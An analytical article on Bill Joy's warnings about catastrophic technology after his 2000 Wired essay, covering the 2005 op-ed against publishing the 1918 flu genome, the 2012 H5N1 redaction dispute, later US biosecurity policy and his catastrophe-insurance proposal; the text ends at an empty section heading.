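# Bill Joy's warnings about catastrophic technology after 2000, including the 2005 op-ed "Recipe for Destruction"

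## From the 2000 essay to 2004: what Joy kept and what he changed

Bill Joy (born 1954) is an American computer engineer who led the design of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system as a graduate student, co-founded the computer maker Sun Microsystems in 1982 and worked there on the Java programming language. Outside computing he is best known for an essay in the April 2000 issue of *Wired* magazine, in which he warned that several promising fields of research could end in human extinction and that scientists should give up some of that research. He returned to the warning for years afterwards in interviews, in a 2005 *New York Times* op-ed against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, in proposals for limits on information, and in his choice of investments. He wrote the op-ed with Ray Kurzweil, who invented the first reading machine for the blind and writes about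 a future in which people merge with intelligent machines. A conversation with Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998 had first alarmed Joy, and Kurzweil later became one of the best-known critics of Joy's proposal to give up research.

### The essay and the first replies

Joy gave a short version of his argument to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in October 1999, which the Academy later printed as *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (2000). The full version, *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), grouped genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) and robotics, including machine intelligence, under the initials GNR. Joy worried most that the products of these fields could copy themselves. A bomb goes off once, while an engineered organism or a microscopic machine might multiply beyond anyone's control. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials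 and closely guarded information, so only states had them. With GNR, he wrote, "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them", so a small group or a single person could do harm on a scale once open only to governments, a danger security writers call an asymmetric threat. Joy rejected moving beyond Earth because it would leave most people behind, and defensive shields because they would come too late and bring dangers as great as the ones they were meant to stop. The remaining option was what he called relinquishment, stopping the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons.

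Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, accepted the danger and said he often defended Joy against people who thought such technologies impossible, but he objected to the breadth of Joy's remedy. He argued that nanotechnology results from a trend towards miniaturisation across all of industry, so there is no single project to halt. Abandoning whole fields would deny treatments to the sick and push the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on it. He proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment instead, such as a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, against building devices that could replicate in the natural environment. He also wanted professional ethics, regulatory oversight, computer-assisted police surveillance and defences designed for each technology. As evidence that defences work, he cited computer viruses,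 estimating that destructive software did damage worth less than a tenth of 1 percent of the benefit people got from computers and networks.

Kurzweil described the disagreement as one about the "granularity" of relinquishment, and their stated positions were fairly close. They still differed on two problems. The first was whether defence can keep up with attack. In Walker's *An Interview with Bill Joy*, also from 2000, Joy said that defending against engineered viruses would take a perfect immune system, able to handle unknown threats as well as known ones, and he called that impossible. The second was how to tell forbidden work from permitted work. Joy had noted in the essay that GNR research does not divide cleanly into commercial and military uses. Much of it is what policy writers now call dual-use research, meaning work with a legitimate purpose whose results could also cause harm.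 Joy reasoned that the harder it is to separate commercial from military uses, the harder it is to verify relinquishment. By that reasoning, Kurzweil's narrow limits are easier to accept than Joy's broad ones but harder to police, because an inspector can more easily tell that a whole field has closed down than that one kind of experiment has stopped. Kurzweil did not address this in his reply.

In *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) made a different criticism, that Joy had extrapolated from present technology to future disaster and ignored the social institutions that can change a technology's course. Their best example was genetically modified food, which looked unstoppable in the late 1990s until protesters, regulators and shoppers turned against it. Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds, and a company that had earned under $1 million from licensing one modified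 corn faced costs in the hundreds of millions when the corn turned up where it should not have. This is good evidence that a society can slow down a product that needs customers, but much weaker evidence that it can restrain a lone attacker, who needs neither customers nor a licence. Brown and Duguid's second criticism was stronger. They thought the refusal of conscientious scientists to take part looked feeble next to the catastrophe Joy had described.

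### Weekly talks and a book that never appeared

Readers commonly found the essay's remedies thin. Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, found that by October of that year Joy was speaking or writing on the subject at least once a week, yet offered few practical proposals beyond relinquishment. Joy later said he had deliberately left a set of solutions out of the essay because it would have made the essay less striking. He also said he had published a short list of suggestions in a *Washington Post* op-ed soon after the essay, and wished it had received more attention.

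He suggested other remedies in his talks. Castillo reported in *Chief Sun Scientist Worries About Technology's Effects* that at Harvard in May 2000 he named genetically engineered pathogens as the most immediate threat and said the law would have to distinguish more precisely between speech and a weapon once computer code could be either. "We may have to amend the Constitution," he said, but he did not propose a body to oversee technology. At a conference in Camden, Maine, later that year, he called for scientists to swear something like the Hippocratic oath, an idea already in the *Wired* essay. The Christian Science Monitor reported in *'Do no harm,' scientists are told* that the Institute for Social Invention in London had already drafted one.

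Joy had not fully decided whom he feared most. He told Salon (2000) in April that he was not worried about commercial companies and that he wanted to avoid reaching the point where "crazy people" could cause a disaster. But he told Walker that he worried less about a James Bond villain than about a normal business venture with a disastrous outcome that nobody had foreseen. The difference matters for policy because liability can restrain a company, which has assets and a reputation to lose, but someone who wants to start a plague will ignore it, and the main hope is to keep the means out of his hands. Joy never chose between the two fears, and his later proposals contain a remedy for each.

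Meanwhile, Joy was trying to turn the essay into a book. In *Joy After Sun*, a *Fortune* interview with Schlender (2003), he said the aftermath of the article had taken up much of his time for a couple of years, and he counted the book as the "sixth phase" of his career. He told Reiss (2003), in *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, that he had written two complete manuscripts. The first was a wake-up call that he no longer thought anyone needed. He did not say why, but elsewhere in the interview he said that his biggest worry in 2000 had been public inattention and that the attacks of 11 September 2001 had changed that. The second was prescriptive, and he was holding it back because he was not satisfied with his prescriptions. "You don't get two shots at something like this," he said. By January 2005 he had shelved the project, according to a news report that the Greek open-source association ΕΕΛ/ΛΑΚ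 (2005) reposted to its mailing list.

Joy deserves credit for not publishing a programme he disbelieved. Still, the second manuscript is probably the best evidence that his critics had found a real gap. After more than three years of work, the person most closely identified with relinquishment could not write a version of it that convinced him. He told Reiss that few of the criticisms had been well considered, but that the most interesting ones dealt with what needs to be done, which he had been unable to resolve to his own satisfaction in the book.

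Sun announced on 9 September 2003 that Joy was leaving after 21 years, with no definite plans. His interviews that autumn dealt mostly with software, but they also contain an answer to Kurzweil's argument from computer viruses. Joy asked Schlender why nobody had yet released a version of Sobig, a virus then in the news, that wiped hard disks, since this would have taken almost no extra effort. He made the same point to Reiss a few weeks later, saying that the world had simply been lucky and that "hope is a lousy defense." That phrase became the headline of the *Wired* interview, though it referred to computer viruses, not biological ones. Kurzweil had attributed the light damage to good defences, whereas Joy thought attackers had not bothered to do worse. The damage figures alone cannot settle which of them was right, because damage would be low under either explanation until someone decided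 to write a worse virus. Kurzweil still rejected relinquishment. In *Kurzweil and Joy on the 21st century*, Piquepaille quoted him that October calling it "completely ineffectual as a strategy" and saying there was no choice but to prepare defences.

### The *Wired* interview of December 2003

Joy said the criticism had not really affected him and that he stood by everything he had written. His only regrets were that *Wired* had chosen the title and that online readers could not easily tell his words from the long passage he had quoted from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. He thought public attention had improved since 2000, but he doubted that people had drawn the right lessons from the 2001 attacks. He rejected President Bush's idea of ridding the world of evil and wanted instead to give "the good guys a head start". He thought the public still did not understand epidemics and had treated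 even SARS, the respiratory disease that had spread internationally that year, as "just a TV story" about people in masks.

By 2003 Joy had changed his view of who should enforce restraint. In the 2000 essay he had called for a verification regime like the one for biological weapons but on an unprecedented scale, covering computer networks as well as physical sites, and had conceded that people would resist the loss of privacy and freedom of action. When Reiss suggested in 2003 that this was the same kind of infringement Joy disliked in the war on terrorism, Joy replied, "I'm not saying the government should do it." He said centralised strategies did not work, citing Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon programme under Admiral John Poindexter that aimed to find terrorists by searching huge collections of personal data. Scientific communities would have to police themselves, he said, with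 help from an oath and from international organisations that promote ethical conduct, such as Pugwash, the series of conferences at which scientists have discussed nuclear arms control since 1957.

Joy also changed his mind, or at least his emphasis, about how restraint would affect civil liberties. In 2000 he treated some loss of privacy as necessary to enforce relinquishment. By 2004 he feared that governments would create a police state by protecting people from terrorists, and he argued that citizens "may have to give up some of the power of high technology" to keep their freedoms. The two positions are compatible, but in 2004 he still sought relinquishment while leaving out inspectors, the only means of enforcing it he had ever described.

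An oath alone is not enough, because it binds only people with a conscience and the asymmetric threat comes from people without one. The proposal makes sense only on Joy's premise from 2000 that knowledge is the scarce ingredient. If an attacker depends on what respectable scientists discover and publish, those scientists can keep knowledge from the attacker by holding back. On that view, the decision to publish matters more than almost anything else a scientist does, and Joy went on to criticize what scientists published. When Reiss asked what would make scientists accept limits, he answered "Catastrophe", and complained that researchers wanted to put the gene sequences of pathogens on the internet. After one serious accident, he said, the public would want to throw them in jail. He raised this objection almost two years before he and Kurzweil made it together in their op-ed on the 1918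 virus. His answer also openly showed a weakness in self-policing, since he expected scientists to adopt it only after the disaster it was supposed to prevent.

His other theme was money. Investors kept funding genomics, nanotechnology and robotics, he said, "Because they don't have to pay the bill." Markets cannot deal with costs that nobody enters in the accounts, and he thought catastrophic events and the value of human survival were the clearest cases. He had applied the same reasoning to a trivial problem in the *Fortune* interview, telling Schlender that spam flourished because sending e-mail was free and that charging for it could hold spam back. In 2003 he had no equivalent charge to propose for potentially catastrophic research, and he expected no action while the Bush administration was in office. He also counted the environment among the things markets mishandle, and listed limiting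 "our own greed" alongside limiting rogue individuals and states.

### Disease and the environment in 2004

Heron's *Bill Joy in NYT* summarises a 2004 *New York Times Magazine* article by Jon Gertner in which Joy suggested compulsory insurance against catastrophe for risky research. This was a charge missing from his earlier proposals, and he would develop the idea in 2006. He also wanted scientific guilds with the authority to keep some knowledge secret, a much firmer measure than an oath. He put the chance of a "civilization changing event" at perhaps as high as 50 percent. This figure isn't directly comparable with the philosopher John Leslie's estimate of at least 30 percent, quoted in the 2000 essay, because Leslie was estimating the risk of human extinction and Joy's category was much looser. Joy's examples in the article were mainly biological, including pandemic disease, insecure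 laboratories and copies of the plague genome on the web.

Ito (2004), in *Brainstorm 2004 notes*, recorded Joy's remarks at the Brainstorm conference in July 2004. Joy expected some crisis to draw attention away from terrorism and war, and suggested it could be a global pandemic, an irreversible shift in the climate, or overconsumption of resources such as oil. He said a pandemic might bring new respect for natural systems and a focus on health, a climate shift might teach people to live in balance with nature, and an oil shortage might produce "a century of efficiency". Neither nanotechnology nor robots appear in Ito's notes.

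The few lines of notes are limited evidence of how Joy's views had changed, particularly as he was predicting what would seize public attention, not ranking every danger he believed in. Gertner's article shows that he still worried about nanotechnology that year, and his interest in disease was not new, since he had put engineered pathogens first at Harvard in 2000. The clearer change concerns the environment. In 2000 he had told Walker that environmental damage was an indirect threat, the sum of many people's reasonable behaviour, and that the direct threat from new technologies was "more dire". By 2004 he was naming climate change and oil next to a pandemic, without suggesting they were the lesser problem.

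According to the report that ΕΕΛ/ΛΑΚ reposted, Joy had spent part of his time since leaving Sun learning about new energy technologies, a field he considered ripe for venture investment, and was looking for profitable ways to use new materials to reduce dependence on oil. He had already co-founded a small venture firm, HighBAR Ventures, with two Sun colleagues in 1999. But his attention had begun to shift towards disease and the environment before January 2005, when he joined the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins and made investing his main work.

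## The 2005 op-ed against publishing the 1918 influenza genome

In October 2005, nine months after Joy joined Kleiner Perkins, two journals published the kind of data he had complained about to Reiss. The data came from the influenza virus that killed an estimated 50 million people in the pandemic of 1918 and 1919. On 6 October, *Nature* published the sequences of the last three of the virus's eight genes, which Jeffery Taubenberger's group at the Armed Forces Institute of Pathology had deciphered. A day later, *Science* published a paper by Terrence Tumpey of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and colleagues, who had reconstructed the whole virus and tested it on mice. CIDRAP's *Scientists recreate 1918 flu virus, see parallels with H5N1* (2005) reported that every mouse given the virus died, while mice infected with an ordinary flu strain from 1991 survived. As a condition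 of publication, the researchers placed the full sequence in GenBank, the public genetic sequence database run by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

The researchers had in mind the threat from H5N1, a strain of bird flu that had infected at least 116 people in Southeast Asia since December 2003 and killed 60 of them, though it did not yet pass easily between people. Anthony Fauci, director of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, and Julie Gerberding, director of the CDC, made the government's case for publishing in *Unmasking the 1918 Influenza Virus* (2005). They said H5N1 already had five of the ten genetic changes associated with human transmission of the 1918 virus, so scientists could now watch for the others. They also hoped the work would lead to new drugs and vaccines.

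### Late doubts and two calls for removal

*Science* had consulted the directors of the CDC, Fauci's institute and the federal Office of Biotechnology Activities, who all thought the benefits far outweighed the risks. At the last minute Michael Leavitt, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, insisted that the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) also examine the work. The NSABB, which advises the government on dual-use research, had only begun meeting that year. It unanimously endorsed both papers, but according to American Scientist's *The Fear of the Known* (2012), the late doubts within the government nearly prevented publication.

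Two editorials in *Science* defended the decision to publish. Phillip Sharp, a Nobel laureate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in the same issue as the paper that people could be reassured by the process because public agencies, scientists and journals had all taken part. A week later, in *Better Never Than Late* (2005), the journal's editor-in-chief, Donald Kennedy, described Leavitt's intervention. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research*, Kennedy maintained that *Science* could and would have published the paper whatever the board decided, because a presidential directive leaves research open unless the government classifies it. If the editor felt free to ignore the board, the process was much less reassuring than Sharp suggested.

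Kurzweil objected before Joy did. On 9 October his website published *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be ‘un-published’* (2005). He asked the government to take the sequence off the web and suggested sharing it only with scientists who needed it, had passed a security investigation and had signed a non-disclosure agreement backed by criminal penalties. He also wanted Congress to ban government websites from publishing sensitive data on virulent genomes.

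The joint op-ed, "Recipe for Destruction", appeared in the *New York Times* on 17 October. The journalist Declan McCullagh forwarded part of it to his mailing list that day in *Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy* (2005), where he called some of Joy's earlier warnings "more sound than others".

### The argument and the demands

Kurzweil and Joy called the publication "extremely foolish". They argued that the genome is essentially the design of a weapon of mass destruction, and that no responsible scientist would publish precise designs for an atomic bomb. They considered the genome more dangerous than a bomb design because making the virus requires no rare material such as plutonium or enriched uranium, and because releasing it could do far more harm. They put the toll from an atomic bomb in an American city at about one million, and the toll from releasing a deadly and highly contagious virus at tens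 of millions or more. The point about materials applied Joy's argument from 2000 about knowledge and the asymmetric threat to a single database entry.

They made four demands:

- Scientists should publish specific findings, such as the likely effect of a key mutation, without the full sequence.
- Researchers who could give suitable security assurances might still receive the sequence.
- Scientific organisations should reach international agreements to limit such publications.
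- The government should fund a "new Manhattan Project" to develop defences against new viruses, whether natural or man-made.

Kurzweil and Joy admitted that un-publishing the genome was "a bit like trying to gather the horses back into the barn", and hoped that defences would arrive before anyone needed them. The op-ed is therefore best read as a proposal for handling the next dangerous genome, since it came too late to stop the release of this one.

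"Recipe for Destruction" also shows how far Joy and Kurzweil's old disagreement had narrowed. They wanted restraint over one kind of data, not an end to research on the 1918 virus, and a large programme of the sort of defence Joy had once dismissed. This position is close to the "fine-grained" relinquishment in Kurzweil's early reply to Joy. Joy had moved further, at least on paper. But the joint version omitted Kurzweil's proposals for criminal penalties and an act of Congress. It relied on agreements among scientific organisations and left the role of governments open for discussion. Joy had favoured self-policing by scientists since 2003, so this change may have been his.

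The Foresight Institute, whose nanotechnology guideline Kurzweil had cited in 2000, pointed out in *Kurzweil Joy protest risky natural nanomachine recipe publication* that a virus is a natural molecular machine and that the op-ed's argument against publication would also apply to artificial ones. On that reading, Kurzweil and Joy now agreed on nanotechnology too, though neither had developed that shared position in detail.

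### How well the premises held up

Fauci and Gerberding had already answered the claim that the genome was a weapon design. They said the techniques in the papers were not new and that anyone with the will and the means could already use them. This is a weak reply, because the op-ed was about the sequence. If the techniques were already widespread, the sequence mattered more, and Fauci and Gerberding themselves said researchers had deciphered all of it for the first time. Some scientists shared the op-ed's alarm. CIDRAP quoted Richard Ebright, a bacteriologist at Rutgers University, who said Tumpey's team had constructed "perhaps the most effective bioweapons agent now known" and had given others the procedures for making it.

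The comparison with the atomic bomb drew a sharper objection. Bouphonia's *Ray Kurzweil* (2005), a blog post written the day after the op-ed, noted that bomb designs were already easy to find and that the British government had made its own public. Kurzweil and Joy could reply that the world can tolerate published bomb designs because governments guard the uranium and plutonium, while no such second barrier protects people from a virus. But scarce skill is also a barrier. *American Scientist* noted that specialists had always seen reconstruction of the 1918 virus as a daunting task requiring considerable expertise. Joy's premise that knowledge alone was enough therefore overstated the danger in 2005, at least if "knowledge" meant a published sequence. It may not always do so, because skills and tools spread and a published sequence can't be recalled.

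The predicted death toll has proved to be the op-ed's weakest premise. Tumpey thought the 1918 virus would be unlikely to cause a pandemic today, LabMedica's *Researchers Complete Re-creation of 1918 Virus* reported, because vaccination or infection with related viruses had given many people some protection. *American Scientist* made the same argument in 2012, adding that the world used nearly 450 million doses of flu vaccine a year and that antibiotics could now treat the secondary infections that killed many people in 1918. The CDC said in *Researchers Reconstruct 1918 Pandemic Influenza Virus* (2005) that available antiviral drugs worked against similar viruses.

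These are expert judgements more than measurements. With a world population of about seven billion, 450 million doses would cover roughly 6 percent of people, so most of the protection would have to come from past infection. If treatment alone prevented 98 percent of the 50 million deaths of 1918, a million people would still die, as many as the op-ed attributed to an atomic bomb, and the population has more than tripled since then. So the case against the op-ed's figure depends mainly on Tumpey's claim that existing immunity would stop the virus from spreading widely. If he was right, Kurzweil and Joy chose a poor example. Their rule could still make sense for a virus to which nobody is immune, and they wanted it to cover the sequences of dangerous viruses in general.

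Bouphonia also called pandemic influenza "a lousy bioweapon", following another blogger, and called accidents far more worrying than terrorism. The first point applies to some extent to states and organised groups, which usually want a weapon they can aim. It applies less to the "crazy people" Joy had feared in 2000, who might not care whom they killed. The second point is harder to answer. SARS had already escaped from three laboratories, and researchers were working with the reconstructed 1918 virus below the highest level of containment. Withholding the sequence from the public would not have reduced the risk of an accident, and the op-ed would have let the laboratory work continue.

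The same blogger found the demand for a Manhattan Project odd, citing a biosecurity analyst's figure of $14.5 billion in federal spending on civilian biodefence since 2001. The budget for 2005 was 18 times that of 2001. Kurzweil and Joy could partly answer this objection, because they wanted defences against new viruses in particular, and one of the largest increases the blogger listed, 2,388 percent, was for research on bacterial agents. Joy himself soon put investors' money into pandemic defence.

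The remaining disagreement was about who needed the full sequence. The NSABB wanted it widely available so that other scientists could check the findings and develop tests, treatments and preventive measures. Kurzweil and Joy thought published insights would be enough for most of them and the rest could be vetted for access. But H5N1 was infecting people in Thailand, Vietnam, Cambodia and Indonesia, and an American vetting scheme might well have excluded scientists there. The op-ed did not explain how to include them. No misuse of the 1918 sequence has come to light since, which is mildly reassuring but is little evidence for or against the general rule, because most dangerous information presumably goes unused most of the time.

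### The H5N1 papers

Six years later the NSABB recommended almost exactly what Kurzweil and Joy had asked for. Two research groups with US government funding, led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, had produced H5N1 viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a model for people. Kawaoka submitted his paper to *Nature* and Fouchier sent his to *Science*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, the board reviewed both papers in October 2011 and concluded that the harm of full publication exceeded the benefits. It advised the journals to print the general conclusions but leave out details that would let others repeat the experiments. It also urged the government to create a secure way to share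 those details with people who had a legitimate need.

The journals would accept redaction only if public health officials and others who needed the details had a way to get them, but nobody could make such an arrangement work. In February 2012, experts convened by the World Health Organization recommended full publication. They had considered restricted access and found that international agreements and national laws were obstacles to it. Under one such agreement, countries provide flu virus samples and receive a share of the benefits of research on them, so a country denied the results might stop sending samples.

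American export controls were a further obstacle. They exempt fundamental research, which scientists ordinarily publish and share, but a paper loses that exemption if the government withholds part of it. Passing the missing part to a foreign scientist, even one working in the United States, could then require a licence. Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, recount that officials told the board in March 2012 that redaction would trigger these controls and that selective sharing was not feasible. Michael Imperiale was one of the board members who had recommended redaction. According to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024), they now had to choose between publishing the papers in full and not publishing them at all.

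The board reversed itself, voting unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for a revised version of Fouchier's. It attributed the change to clarifications in the revised manuscripts, unpublished epidemiological data and a classified security briefing. It did not rank these reasons, so it would be wrong to conclude that export law alone defeated redaction. The episode is the closest thing to a trial of the op-ed's central idea, which failed at the step Kurzweil and Joy had described only as "suitable security assurances". In 2012 the government was still trying to create a system for this while two journals waited, but such a system has to exist before a dangerous paper arrives.

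*Nature*'s editors decided afterwards that they would not consider redacting key details or limiting access to selected readers in future. Another journal left the sequence of a new botulinum toxin out of the paper reporting it, on the grounds that printing it before countermeasures existed would be irresponsible. So an editor who acts alone and early can meet the op-ed's first demand. Imperiale and Casadevall thought this was a poor basis for policy, though, because editors lacked clear guidance from the government and usually ended up publishing.

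The NIH had not known that the H5N1 work raised dual-use concerns until the papers were ready, and a government policy issued in March 2012 required agencies to review such projects while they were under way. The NIH reviewed 785 projects and labelled ten as dual-use research of concern, seven of them on influenza. In 2014, after accidents at the CDC involving anthrax and H5N1, the debate shifted towards laboratory accidents, the risk that Bouphonia had put first in 2005.

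### The rules in 2025 and 2026

Current US policy restricts the research much more than the publication. The Dispatch reported that a policy issued in 2024 would have required special review for work on extinct viruses such as the 1918 strain. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump issued an executive order calling for a revised or new policy within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

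The replacement took nearly fifteen months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July, and the NIH announced its release on 28 July in *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The policy bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, defined by seven outcomes that make a biological agent more dangerous and could seriously harm society. One of them is "generating or reconstituting an eradicated or extinct biological agent". The Department of Agriculture and the NIH helped pay for the 1918 reconstruction, but a similar project would very probably get no federal money now. Violators can lose their funding and their eligibility for federal life sciences money for up to five years.

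The same policy only suggests that journals consider special review procedures, and that editors consider giving such manuscripts more scrutiny than ordinary peer review. The op-ed took nearly the opposite approach, which would have let the experiments continue and kept only the sequence private. The policy looks more like a limited version of the relinquishment Joy had proposed in 2000, enforced through grants instead of inspections. It is quite limited, since the government would need new legislation to stop such research altogether, including privately funded work.

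Scientists have raised Kurzweil's old objection to the new U.S. rules on risky pathogen research. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the rules' broad categories would impede the country's ability to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* reports that even Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, thought the wording could prove too permissive, too restrictive, or anything in between. CIDRAP reported that implementation would begin in mid-November 2026, and research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review committees.

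Policymakers have also turned to companies that make DNA to order, a trade that worried Kurzweil in his call of 9 October 2005. Under screening, these companies check both the order and the customer. Since the sequences are already public, the aim is to make the physical material harder to obtain, restoring a barrier that Kurzweil and Joy thought viruses lacked. The government began with voluntary guidance in 2010, as *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes. A framework released in April 2024 made screening a condition of federal life sciences funding, but the 2025 executive order told officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. More than 400 days later, Senator Ossoff (2026) was still asking the White House whether they had done so.

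By late November 2026, a new U.S. policy on DNA screening had appeared. It covers only federally funded science, a gap raised in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's commentary *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* A bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January would go further by directing the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis providers to screen, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, finds support for legal requirements in both parties and in the industry. She also suggests that access to the American market could spread screening abroad without a treaty. That would avoid the need for the international agreements Kurzweil and Joy wanted, which have proved hard to get.

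The op-ed's demand to withhold sequences has returned in the debate about AI models trained on biological data. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model released in 2025, left viruses that infect animals and plants out of its training data. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats governance of biological data as part of prevention, alongside controls on biological AI tools and DNA screening. Federal policy has not gone that far. The July 2026 policy sets up a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology, but it does not prohibit purely computational research, even when it designs new biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern takes part. Leaving data out of a model avoids the difficulty that defeated redaction in 2012, because scientists everywhere can still access the sequences. But it also falls well short of what Kurzweil and Joy asked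 for in 2005, because the sequences stay public.

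## The 2006 proposals: limits on information, catastrophe insurance and personal liability

Four months after the op-ed, Joy set out his later views most fully in *What I'm worried about, what I'm excited about* (2006), a talk at the TED conference in Monterey, California. Huang's *How much do we need to know?* (2006), an interview recorded at the same conference and published in *New Scientist* that June, includes much of the same material. In both, Joy called for limits on access to dangerous information and compulsory insurance against catastrophe. In the talk, he also wanted scientists and engineers to be legally responsible for the consequences of their work.

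### The case for limiting access

Joy began with a short history of restraint. Moral rules such as the Ten Commandments discouraged individuals from harming each other. Once people lived in cities, the idea of individual liberty protected each person from the majority. Nation states fought a series of wars and then reached a rough agreement not to attack each other. Joy described civilisation as a bargain not to use all the power one has.

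None of these arrangements was designed for a private person who can kill as many people as a state can. Joy repeated his argument from 2000 that freely available knowledge and self-replication had made such people possible, and gave downloadable gene sequences as his example. He argued that attack is easier than defence because an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to stop them all. In his view, more technology alone could not solve the problem because it would give attackers more power too, so society also had to limit access to some information. He still wanted "sensible defense", because no restriction would stop every "crazy person".

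The step about defence is the weakest. Joy had told Walker in 2000 that a biological defence would have to be perfect, but an epidemic shrinks once each infected person passes the disease to fewer than one other person on average. Vaccines, tests and treatments can together achieve this even if each fails fairly often. Attackers still have a timing advantage, because they choose when to start and defenders may need months to catch up. That is a good reason to prepare early, but it doesn't show that defence must fail.

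Joy also warned against abandoning the rule of law in response to such attackers, as he thought the United States was doing. He said that a million-dollar attack in 2001 had caused a billion dollars of damage, and then a trillion-dollar response that made the problem worse. Later in the talk he used the same figures to argue for limiting access, saying that nobody can fight at a million-to-one disadvantage. But by his own figures, the damage was only a thousand times the cost of the attack. The other factor of a thousand came from the response, which he considered largely ineffective and which a government could avoid without restricting any information.

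Joy told Huang that limits could "reduce the risk greatly without losing much of our ability to innovate". He gave no evidence for this, and the limits he had in mind went beyond the genome sequences discussed in the op-ed. He now worried that people with bad intent could get the tools used to develop AIDS treatments, flu antivirals and broad-spectrum cures as easily as everyone else. Defenders need those tools most, so restricting them could do much more harm than withholding a sequence.

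Joy did not say in either place who would decide what to restrict. Scientists had shown little sign of doing it themselves. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) cites a 2012 survey in which none of 127 life sciences journals reported refusing a paper on biosecurity grounds. Perhaps few journals had received a paper that deserved refusal, but the survey provides no evidence that scientific journals would restrict dangerous information on their own.

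Joy made his oddest argument for limits when Huang invited him to ask "the god of technology" one question. He asked whether a perfect immune system, besides being impossible, would be a disadvantage, because a perfectly immune creature escapes the selective pressure that drives much of evolution. He reasoned that if society must also stay vulnerable to evolve, attackers will always have an edge and "we had better limit access to some information". He posed this only as a question, and the argument probably doesn't justify a firmer claim. Disease is only one source of selective pressure, and nobody regards the eradication of smallpox as a loss. Societies also adapt mostly by learning, which doesn't require anyone to die.

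Even so, Joy did not expect human extinction this century, though he thought "we could make a pretty big mess". He sounded less calm in the 2000 essay, where, in a passage that Dixon quoted, he asked what people should do if extinction was "a likely, or even possible, outcome" of technology. The two statements don't quite conflict, because the essay set no date and his question covered extinction that was merely possible. The lower estimate fits better with his new proposal for catastrophe insurance, which would be useless if nobody survived to collect it.

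### An actuary instead of a regulator

Joy explained catastrophe insurance with the example of a new drug. A company could sell the drug without a regulator's approval, but would have to buy insurance against the harm it might do, which meant that "you'd have to convince an actuary that it would be safe". Dangerous products would be expensive to insure, and companies would withdraw those with the highest premiums. Joy told Huang that the same process could make companies more liable for environmental damage, and called it "both less regulation and more accountability".

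Suppose, for example, that a laboratory company has assets of $100 million, and its research carries a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that would do $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is 1/1,000 × $10 billion, or $10 million a year. An insurer would charge that amount as a premium, plus its own costs and profit. Without insurance, the company can lose only the $100 million it owns, so its expected loss is 1/1,000 × $100 million, or $100,000 a year, which is 1 percent of the expected damage.

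Suppose a safety system costing $1 million a year would halve the chance of an accident. It would prevent $5 million of expected damage to the public each year, so it is well worth buying. But it would save an uninsured company only $50,000, so the company has no financial reason to install it. An insured company would install it if the insurer cut its premium by $5 million in return.

Economists call a company in this position judgment-proof, because it could not pay what a court ordered. The theory in Shavell (1986), *The Judgment Proof Problem*, supports Joy on two points. Shavell showed mathematically that such companies take too little care and go into dangerous activities too often, as when an electric utility with assets of $100 million builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage. He also showed why the insurance has to be compulsory. In the invented case,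 99 percent of the premium would pay for damage the company could never have been made to cover, so it would be foolish to buy the policy voluntarily.

Joy also did not mention that, under this theory, compulsory insurance makes companies more careful only if the insurer can see how careful they are and adjust the premium. If it can't, a fully insured company doesn't lose money when it causes an accident, so in Shavell's model it takes no care, which is usually worse than having no insurance. An insurer can check whether a laboratory has the right air filters, but accidents may well depend on whether tired staff follow the rules at the end of a shift, which is much harder to check.

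*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found that requiring insurance against the full harm can also shut out people whose work is worth its risk, because they cannot afford the premium before the work earns money. A small, young biotechnology company with a promising drug and no income is one example. The best requirement may therefore be for less than full cover, which brings back part of the original problem.

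The drug was in some ways a poor example. American regulators check that a drug is effective as well as safe, while an actuary would consider only its safety. A drug's risks are also unusually easy to price, because clinical trials produce data on harm before the drug goes on sale. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance adds least for harm to a company's own customers, since a company that hurts its customers tends to lose them. He expects it to add most for catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders, so his argument supports Joy's broader idea more than it supports the drug example.

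### Risks too large or too new to insure

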